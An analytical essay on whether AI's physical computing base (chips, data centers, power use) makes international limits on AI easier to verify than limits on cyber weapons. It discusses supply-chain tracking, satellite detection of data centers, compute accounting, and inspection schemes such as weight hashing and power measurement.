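# Whether AI's physical computing base makes limits on AI easier to verify than limits on cyber weapons

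## What verification requires and why cyber limits resist it

Verification, in arms control, means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreement. Over several decades, states developed ways to do this for nuclear tests and missiles. They have no comparable agreement on cyber weapons, which are programs that damage or disrupt an opponent's computers and whatever those computers run. A common explanation is that nobody could check whether states were complying with one. Many researchers think artificial intelligence (AI), although it is also software, does not face this obstacle, or faces it to a lesser degree. Developers build and run the most advanced AI on thousands of specialised chips in large, power-hungry data centers, and inspectors can count the chips and visit the buildings.

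Limits on malware are hard enough to verify that a limit on AI could be easier to verify and still not be verifiable enough for a cautious government to rely on.

### Confirming what a state declares, finding what it does not

A verifier must confirm that what a party has declared is accurate and find anything relevant that the party has left out.

Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 missile silos, and each side gives the other a list of their locations. Each side then checks the other's list against satellite photographs of the listed sites. It also photographs the rest of the other side's country, because a state that meant to cheat would build its extra silos at unlisted sites. Building a silo takes heavy machinery and leaves a shaft with a hatch on top, so the photographs have a fair chance of showing an undeclared one. Diplomats call satellites and similar tools "national technical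 means", meaning a state's own monitoring equipment, which it can use without the other side's help.

Finding undeclared silos is harder than inspecting declared ones, because inspectors have no list of places to look. It also matters more when a state is determined to cheat, because that state will keep its declared sites within the limits.

A silo is also a proxy for the missile a government fears, and a photograph of a closed hatch does not show whether there is a missile underneath. Counting silos works as arms control because a silo-based missile is of little use without a silo. Proposals to verify limits on AI similarly use chips as a proxy for what the AI can do.

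### Why cyber weapons resist both tasks

*Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) gives four reasons why traditional arms control does not carry over to cyberspace. Borghard and Lonergan were then research fellows at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point.

States cannot measure one another's relative cyber strength. A negotiator can count warheads, or pounds of poison gas, and work out a balanced cut. A cyber weapon is code, which its owner can regenerate after supposedly destroying it, so a count would mean little. Some cyber weapons also work only against one target, for which the attacker has prepared special tools and a way in. Borghard and Lonergan accept that outsiders may be able to gauge the skill of a state's hackers better than the size of its arsenal, but they doubt that an agreement could ration skill.

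Governments are also uncertain about the effects of cyber technology. New nuclear weapons took a long time to develop, often in view of rivals, which gave states time to adjust an agreement or prepare a response. Cyberattack methods change with little or no warning, so a treaty listing the dangerous ones could be out of date before the parties signed it. The US Department of Defense acknowledged in 2011 that there was no international consensus on what a "cyber weapon" is, and Roguski (2021), in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, saw no progress ten years later.

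Monitoring compliance is also a problem, because both of the verifier's tasks fail. If a state honestly declares a cyber weapon, an inspector has to read the code to confirm the declaration. The weapon works by exploiting a flaw in the target's software. Roguski, a lecturer in international law, explains that once other states know the code, they can repair the flaw and update their malware detection, which makes the weapon useless. A missile, by contrast, still works after it has been inspected. Governments guard their knowledge of such flaws closely. In 2017 Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, described calls to disclose them immediately as "tantamount to unilateral disarmament".

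Searching for undeclared weapons is harder still. Borghard and Lonergan point out that people can write malicious software almost anywhere, so a search would have to cover all of a government's networks, and it would reveal their weak points to the inspectors. Remote monitoring is no substitute, because the cyber equivalent of satellite photography is breaking into a rival's networks, which the rival may mistake for the start of an attack. Burgers and Robinson (2018) note in *Keep Dreaming* that observers can watch for a missile silo's hatch to open, but cyber weapons have no equivalent sign. They also describe the American attempt in the 1990s to control exports of strong encryption software. Philip Zimmermann published the entire source code of one banned program as a book, which any reader could scan back into a computer, and another opponent of the controls printed encryption code on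 a T-shirt.

Enforcement is hard even after someone detects a breach. The injured state has to establish who was responsible with enough confidence to justify a response and persuade the treaty's other members, and much time may have passed by then. It also has to find a proportionate penalty for damage that may be purely virtual. Burgers and Robinson describe how attribution went wrong when hackers broke into US government systems during the Clinton presidency. American officials suspected Iraq for days, but the hackers were four teenagers, two of them American, one Canadian and one Israeli.

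Of these difficulties, only monitoring compliance is strictly a problem of verification. The others concern what to write into a treaty and what to do when someone breaks it, and being able to count hardware would not obviously solve them for AI. A government that knew the location of every chip on earth would still struggle to predict what next year's AI systems will be able to do, or to agree with its rivals on a fair balance.

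### What defenders of cyber arms control reply

Defenders of cyber limits answer that verification has looked hopeless before. *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (The National Interest, 2018) begins with the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946. Under the plan, a supranational authority would have controlled or regulated the mining, refining and use of uranium. Its drafters thought that nothing weaker could detect cheating. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and some observers concluded that nuclear arms control would never succeed.

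Limits on nuclear weapons became easier to verify as the instruments improved, along with the organisations and habits that grew up around them. In 1949 American aircraft with radiation sensors detected the first Soviet nuclear test. In 1958 American and Soviet scientists concluded that a network of seismic sensors could locate suspicious tremors for inspectors to investigate. Some American scientists worried that the seismographs of the day would miss small underground explosions, and Soviet leaders resisted the inspections that Washington wanted. The treaty of 1963 therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, the ocean and outer space, where American leaders believed radiation sensors would suffice. Seismographs improved, the superpowers began to exchange geological data, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 extended the ban underground. Reconnaissance satellites meanwhile ended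 the worst American guesses about how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had.

This history is a good argument for patience. It also has a lesson for AI, since the negotiators of 1963 fitted the limit to what their sensors could detect and left the rest for later. If it is meant as a forecast about cyber weapons, I think it is weak. Explosions shake the ground and silos show up in photographs, so better instruments had something to detect. Stored malware gives off no such signal, and it is hard to say what a better sensor would detect.

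Another defence of cyber limits is that a convention could prohibit certain attacks, such as those on power grids, without limiting the code each state holds. Verifiers would then not have to search for hidden code. After an attack, a joint international body would work out who was behind it. This is a serious proposal because attribution has improved, as Borghard and Lonergan grant. But it does not answer the sceptics' objection, because nobody checks what states possess and the parties learn of a breach from the damage. That may be tolerable for cyberattacks, which seldom do harm as great or as permanent as a nuclear strike. Whether it would be tolerable for AI depends on how much harm the first violation could do.

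### Models, chips and operations

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training, in which the model processes a large amount of data and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. The trained weights are a file that its owner can store, send or copy like any other. Running the finished model is called inference.

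Training and inference both consist of enormous amounts of arithmetic. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. Ordinary processors are far too slow for the largest runs, so developers use AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which perform many of these operations in parallel. "Compute" is the general word for this computing power, whether measured in chips or in operations.

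The two measures are connected. Take 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and run them for ninety days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

These are round numbers for illustration. A verifier who knows how many chips a state has, how fast they are and how long they have been running can multiply the three to calculate the largest training run the state could have completed, but no similar calculation exists for malware.

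### Limits on capacity, possession and use

"A limit on AI" can mean quite different things, and the hardware bears on them very unequally.

A limit on capacity restricts the means of making and running AI models. Of all AI limits, it is the most like a limit on missile silos. It could cap the number of AI chips a state holds, or forbid training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, known as a compute threshold. Washington already restricts China's capacity unilaterally. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under license, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules further, including for chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power.

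A treaty limiting possession might forbid anyone to have a model with certain abilities, or require that its weights stay with a few named holders. Verifiers would then have to track a file, which can be copied as easily as malware. Counting chips helps only indirectly, by showing who could have trained such a model and who could run it on a large scale.

A limit on use governs what people do with models they are allowed to have. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached such an understanding in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day, in an interview reported by The Straits Times, that under the understanding AI must not act autonomously in major military actions and a person must take part in any decision to begin one. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI but, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026),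 gave no details of their content, timing or application. The Chinese wording is looser. In the passage from the state news agency Xinhua that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", but the passage includes no specific rule about military operations.

According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be...*, as of November 28 neither government had published a method of checking compliance, and the two sides had not decided which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough.

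Chips would be of little help in checking this understanding. Two command centers could have identical hardware, run the same model and use almost the same amount of electricity. In one, an officer reads each recommendation and decides whether to act on it, while in the other, the recommendation goes straight to the missile battery. The breach lies entirely in the chain of command, and a government could switch from the lawful arrangement to the unlawful one on the first day of a war. To rule this out, a verifier would need to see military procedures and records of actual decisions, which is close to the access to government networks that states refuse in the cyber case.

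The other AI undertakings between Washington and Beijing contain even less to verify. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel. The White House gave no date for opening the channel, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other.

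Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel was not yet operating on November 16, when VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

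An incident channel restricts nothing, so there is no compliance to check. It is the kind of confidence-building measure that Borghard and Lonergan thought possible between cyber adversaries, even though they dismissed cyber arms control. The existence of such a channel is therefore no evidence that limits on AI are easier to verify than limits on cyber weapons.

### The argument in six premises

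The argument that limits on AI are easier to verify than limits on cyber weapons applies mainly to limits on capacity. It applies to limits on possession only with further assumptions, and hardly at all to limits on use.

1. **The hardware is observable.** AI chips and the data centers around them are physical objects that outsiders can see and count.
2. **Its use can be checked.** At a declared data center, a verifier can tell permitted work from forbidden work, such as a training run above the threshold.
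3. **Hidden hardware can be found.** A state cannot keep enough undeclared chips to matter without a serious risk that someone will discover them.
4. **Compute bounds capability.** A party that lacks the compute cannot make or run the most dangerous systems, however good its programmers are.
5. **Control survives the end of training.** The limits keep their force once a model's weights exist as a file that people can copy, modify and improve.
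6. **States can accept the inspection.** Checking does not expose so much that governments refuse it, as they do with their networks.

If all six premises hold, states can verify limits on AI even where they could not verify equivalent limits on cyber weapons. The premises also depend on one another. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute a dangerous model needs to a tenth. The chips would be as visible as before, but a state could cheat with a tenth as many hidden chips, so inspectors would have to find much smaller undeclared stocks.

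## What makes AI computing power observable

The case for the first premise, that outsiders can see and count AI hardware, comes mainly from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and human talent) and concludes that compute is the easiest to govern, because it has four properties that the others lack or have to a lesser degree.

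Compute is detectable because a large cluster of AI chips fills a building the size of several football fields, needs heavy power and cooling equipment, and requires permits before construction. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip doing one user's work cannot do another's at the same time, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm at once. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one is. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a verifier has few factories to watch.

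Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate data and algorithms low on detectability, along with trained models, which are what governments actually worry about.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief, repeats the four properties and adds a separate premise, that advanced AI requires compute. The brief also describes a gap in excludability. A developer that cannot get chips at home can rent time on chips in another country, and a verifier who only tracks shipments would miss this. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data center does not reveal which models it hosts.

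### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

An AI chip begins as a design, and when Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for the designs used in data centers. A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor could not appear quickly.

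The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these machines to make the chip's logic, the part that does the arithmetic. The UN brief puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. High-bandwidth memory, made by stacking memory chips, supplies data fast enough to keep the logic busy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the three companies that produce this memory.

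The last difficult step is packaging. The manufacturer places the logic and the memory stacks side by side on a densely wired piece of silicon, so data travels only a short distance. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale or quality.

Verifiers can count chips at each of these steps. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which verifiers track every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building. The parties would shut down any factory whose output verifiers could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to work today because a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret.

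These assessments cover only technical feasibility, and the United States and China don't have equal influence over the chip supply chain. Its most important companies are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The US government already uses its influence over them to restrict China's supply, while Chinese inspectors could count chips at TSMC only with permission. Tracking new chips would also miss those sold before the tracking began.

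### China's separate supply chain

China is building a supply chain that bypasses most of these companies. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, the foundry SMIC makes them, and the memory maker CXMT has begun to produce high-bandwidth memory. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of the country, so SMIC's best circuits are about half as dense as TSMC's.

In a 2026 report, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia in 2026. The gap in computing power is much wider, because the newest Ascend performs about half as many operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. To compare chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match them on paper.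 Huawei's projected output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Much of Huawei's production still depends on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading chip of 2025 found logic made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips for 2026 contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the total use a slower kind of memory, and the remaining half a million or so use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei might reach about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Epoch AI roughly calculates 12 to 18 million for 2030, on optimistic assumptions about new memory factories.

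Other estimates are hard to reconcile with these. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. A hundredfold increase on Epoch AI's figure for 2026 would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The two estimates may start from different baselines, perhaps because one counts only chips made without foreign parts, and a verifier would want to know which chips each estimate includes.

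China's chip supply chain also has few independent suppliers, so inspectors with access to SMIC and the memory makers could probably count China's output as easily as TSMC's. Without access, outsiders must rely on indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip counts explains that the Nvidia figures come from the company's published revenue and from chip prices, while the Huawei figures combine outside analysts' estimates.

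### Counting chips by owner

The revenue method has passed one useful test. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the Blackwell generation that followed, excluding China. Epoch AI's model, based on revenue and prices, had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The 15% error for Blackwell is respectable for an outsider without access to the order books. The uncertainty is larger for most chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a typical range of a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

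Epoch AI then works out who bought the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the company. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known firms and unknown owners.

Such a high share is possible partly because a few companies own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They are also public companies, which publish earnings reports for investors. A state that meant to cheat would not publish such reports, and the estimates exclude smuggled chips.

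Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips, but not where they are or who uses them. A company based in one country may keep its chips in another, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the big cloud companies' compute.

### Finding the buildings and estimating their power

Locating the chips has proved harder than tracing their owners, although the figures are improving quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue held only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the catalogue covered 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026, and the estimate was 46% by December 3. The 90% confidence interval on the December figure runs from 30% to 79%, so the two-point increase means little.

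According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the catalogue, researchers often learn a site's county from news reports or permits, then find the building in satellite images. In Madison County, Mississippi, they knew from a newspaper that Amazon was building data centers in the area. They looked for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it and matched them to those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. The combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse.

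The cooling equipment also shows how much power the site can use. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and at the density of a modern AI data center, the equipment that removes the heat usually has to stand outside, around the building or on its roof. Researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products converts those measurements into cooling capacity. Researchers then divide the capacity by a factor that accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies, to get the IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment. Multiplying the IT power by a second factor, typically 1.2 to 1.4, gives the power of the whole site.

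At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 MW by the standard industry conversion.

Some estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. When it misidentified the type of cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its model returned 1.5 GW, an absurd figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard building design has no obvious fans outside, and one such building can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Some sites may also be underground or inside other industrial plants, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden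 in this way.

The method works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data center in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when the land was cleared. Images from June 2025 show coloured smears over some of the cooling towers, a sign that the fans were turning, and the researchers concluded that the first building was running. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above the same building. Two more buildings had started up by August, and Epoch AI now estimates the site's capacity at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

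Huawei did not hide Horinger, however. Construction began with an official ceremony, a local government announced the completion of one building, and the estimate of the number of chips relied partly on a published figure for how full the racks were. With satellite images alone, the site's power could still have been estimated, but the number of chips would have been a guess. Horinger is also one of the few Chinese sites in the catalogue. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, counted three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributed the low number to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building.

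A private organisation got these results using commercial satellites and public records, and it has looked mainly for large sites. A government with its own satellites and informants should find more. But the 46% consists mostly of American buildings whose owners had little reason to conceal them, so it is poor evidence of how many hidden buildings a verifier would find.

### How many chips and megawatts a threshold implies

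How much a verifier has to see depends on the limit. Proposed agreements have set training compute thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One way to translate a threshold into hardware is to consider a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. Each chip therefore contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP over the whole run:

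10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips

Sastry and colleagues put the power of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip, so the servers for the run would need about 37 MW. Epoch AI estimates that networking and storage add roughly 14%. Cooling and other overheads add another 20% to 40%, bringing the total to 50 to 60 MW at full load. The number of chips and the power needed both rise in proportion to the threshold.

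| Training threshold | H100s for 100 days | Power for the servers | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.37 MW | 0.5–0.6 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3.7 MW | 5–6 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 37 MW | 50–60 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 370 MW | 500–600 MW |

Breaking a limit of 10^27 FLOP on this schedule would require a site nearly as large as the fifth-largest in Epoch AI's catalogue. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 37 servers would be enough. Those servers would draw as much power as 500 or 600 American homes, based on the rate of one gigawatt per million homes used in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Data centers can be reliably identified in satellite images only when they are many times that size.

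The table's assumptions also make verification look easier than it may be. According to Epoch AI, most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, so 10^26 FLOP may require closer to 14,500 chips. A violator could also spread the work over a year and need just over a quarter of the chips in the table.

Newer chips reduce the power needed as well. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, uses 946 MW of IT power for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kW each. Horinger, which has older Huawei chips, uses about 2.1 kW each. The equipment for the 10^26 FLOP run would draw about 25 MW at Colossus 2's efficiency and about 61 MW at Horinger's, so a state that depends on less efficient chips would have more heat to hide.

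China's chip production is less than 4% of Nvidia's, a severe handicap in a race with the United States. But the absolute number matters more to a verifier, and 880,000 H100-equivalents could equip thirty clusters of the size in the example. The 3.36 million chips that Epoch AI could not assign to a named owner or to China could equip more than a hundred, if each is worth one H100. Most of them are probably in the data centers of ordinary small companies. Still, tracing 78% of the world's chips is far from enough to rule out one secret training run, even at the higher thresholds.

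Counts of H100-equivalents err on the side of caution in one respect, because they are based on chips' specified performance. Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The run failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A verifier who assumed that every Ascend chip performed as specified would overestimate what its owner could train.

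### Malware needs computers too

AI and malware both have a physical base, so having one does not explain the contrast between AI and cyber weapons. People write and test malware on computers, which an inspector could count and an owner could unplug.

Counting machines would not help verify limits on cyber weapons, because malware needs only a few ordinary computers, which governments, businesses and households already have. A small team with a dozen laptops may be a greater cyber threat than a ministry that has ten thousand but employs no hackers.

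AI computing power is useful as evidence because it is large in scale and specialised. A large cluster is visible through its cooling towers and its demand for power. The chips are worth counting because they are so specialised that few buyers need tens of thousands of them for anything but AI. This specialisation also explains why so few factories make them.

Lowering the threshold weakens the advantage of scale more than the advantage of specialised chips. At a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, a verifier has both. At 10^24 FLOP, most of the advantage of scale is gone, because 37 servers fit easily into an ordinary office building. The chips are still specialised products, and a verifier could learn from factory records that someone bought them, even if it could not tell from satellite images where they went.

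Specialisation has limits too. The current era of AI began around 2012 on graphics processors, which were originally developed to draw images on a screen and which millions of people still own for playing games. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only dedicated AI chips and leave open whether gaming hardware could also be used to break an agreement. If a dangerous model ever needed so little compute that gaming hardware was enough, verifiers would again have to search for ordinary computers.

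## Checking what declared data centers are used for

The number of chips a state has limits how much it can compute, but inspectors can't tell from that number what the chips were used for. The same H100s can train a model, answer customers' questions and plan air strikes at different times, with no change to the hardware. Inspectors could verify a treaty banning all three uses by counting chips alone, but most proposals forbid some uses and allow others, so inspectors also have to learn what the chips at a declared site are doing. Visiting the site may not be enough, because training a beneficial model and training a criminal one take the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*.

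Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break the problem into subgoals. Three of them concern declared data centers. The verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs came from the process the owner reported, so that a run of 10^26 FLOP does not pass as one of 10^25. It has to confirm that test results are genuine and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. And it has to confirm that the declared work accounts for everything the data center did. (The remaining subgoal is to find data centers that nobody declared.)

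Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to check how data centers are used, called compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. Suppose a data center has 100,000 H100s, and the verifier confirms 95% of their running time over 100 days. The other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running throughout. At 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP per chip, as in the earlier example, they could complete a run of about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That margin is tolerable if the limit is 10^26 FLOP, but far too wide if it is 10^24. Even with a limit of 10^26, ten such data centers could exceed it by pooling their unverified chip time.

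Baker and colleagues list six sources of evidence, or "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

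### Saved weights and partial re-running

Shavit's proposal relies on the fact that a model's training data and settings almost exactly determine its weights at any point in training. A copy of the weights can therefore serve as a fingerprint of the run.

The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, pauses the chip at random moments and copies whichever of the model's weights are in its memory. The timing is random because an owner who could predict it could load a harmless model just before each copy. The firmware then calculates a hash of the copy, a short string of characters that would almost certainly differ if even one weight changed. The inspector sees only this hash, so the owner doesn't have to reveal the weights. The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data in the order the model processed it, the settings, and full copies of the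 weights saved at intervals.

Later an inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the owner has to produce a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights. Re-running a whole transcript would take as much compute as the original run, so the verifier re-runs only a few stretches between saved copies of the weights. It starts from one copy, trains on the recorded data and checks that the result is close to the next copy. The match is only approximate because small hardware effects make even identical runs diverge. If the transcript passes these checks, it shows how much compute the run used and what data it was trained on.

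Developers would not hand such transcripts to a rival, so Shavit proposes doing the re-running on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart call such trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

The same cluster could also test models. A state might submit a less dangerous model for testing than the one it deploys. Comparing hashes of the two models' weights would expose the switch, if both sides trust the hardware that computes the hashes. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing AI models is immature. Even a genuine result may therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

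The scheme is most vulnerable to forged transcripts. An owner could invent a plausible training history that ends at the right weights, and researchers have already fooled earlier versions of this check. A state might even use more compute on the forgery than it used on the forbidden run. One remedy is to make developers submit a hash of their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know what weights will result. But Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning in which the training data is generated only during the run. He left reliable proof of a transcript as an open problem, and Baker and colleagues still list it as unfinished research.

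### How many checks are enough

A verifier does not have to inspect every chip. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a violation, one random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a forbidden run uses 1% of the declared chips (f = 1%), 299 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. If it uses 0.1%, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks, so a large forbidden run is much easier to catch than a small one. The total number of chips matters only because it affects f. The table assumes a state with one million declared H100s and uses the 100-day runs from the earlier example.

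| Training threshold | H100s in the forbidden run | Share of the declared chips | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.029% | 10,300 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 0.29% | 1,030 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 2.9% | 102 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 29% | 9 |

Using fewer chips for longer does not help the violator much, because inspectors come back while the run is still going. Shavit estimates that it raises the chance of evasion by less than 5%. His formula counts a chip as evidence only if it happened to save a copy of its weights during the period under inspection. If a chip saves a copy every ten days on average, the chance of that within a month is 95%. The formula also excludes copies saved before a run crosses the limit, because they are not evidence of a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit.

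On these terms, Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, within a month and with 90% probability, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. He assumed there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear sites, had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten already count 20.2 million frontier chips, about double Shavit's assumption, which would roughly double the staff needed.

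The arithmetic assumes that the inventory is complete and the logs are genuine. If the chips that did the forbidden work were never on the list, f is zero and no number of checks will find them. If inspectors miss a forged log half the time, they need twice as many checks, and if they miss it every time, checking won't help.

The same formula also gives the chance of a false accusation. Suppose 1% of checks on an honest state go wrong because of a software bug or a faulty component. Then 300 checks have a 95% chance of turning up at least one apparent violation, and will turn up about three on average. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating. If the verifier excused every fault, a cheat could blame the equipment. He proposes measuring the usual faults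 in advance and agreeing on a procedure for investigating them. That sounds right, but his draft doesn't specify the procedure.

### Evidence from inside the chip

Verifiers can also use remote attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key stored in its circuits to sign a statement about the software it is running. No other method gives them such a detailed view of what a chip does. Some versions of the necessary security features are already common in commercial chips because customers want protection from hackers.

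Attestation works only if nobody has extracted the chip's key and the manufacturer is honest. Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and he relies on inspectors finding the damage afterwards. Trusting the manufacturer is harder between rivals, since China would have to trust chips designed by Nvidia and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey of ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture, which found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. A saboteur could even change the impurities in the silicon, which no software update can repair. Attestation may be good enough for a government that is checking companies at home, but it is weak evidence between the United States and China.

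Chips also report their power use and temperature, but these readings have a similar weakness because the operator's own software collects them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI training from the readings. It reached 98% accuracy even when operators tried to disguise their work, although it caught only 43% of training under the hardest disguise. However, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) note in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could invent the readings or replay old ones from permitted work.

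### Measuring power from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including idling. Using only the current, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognizable by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights, because memory speed limits that step.

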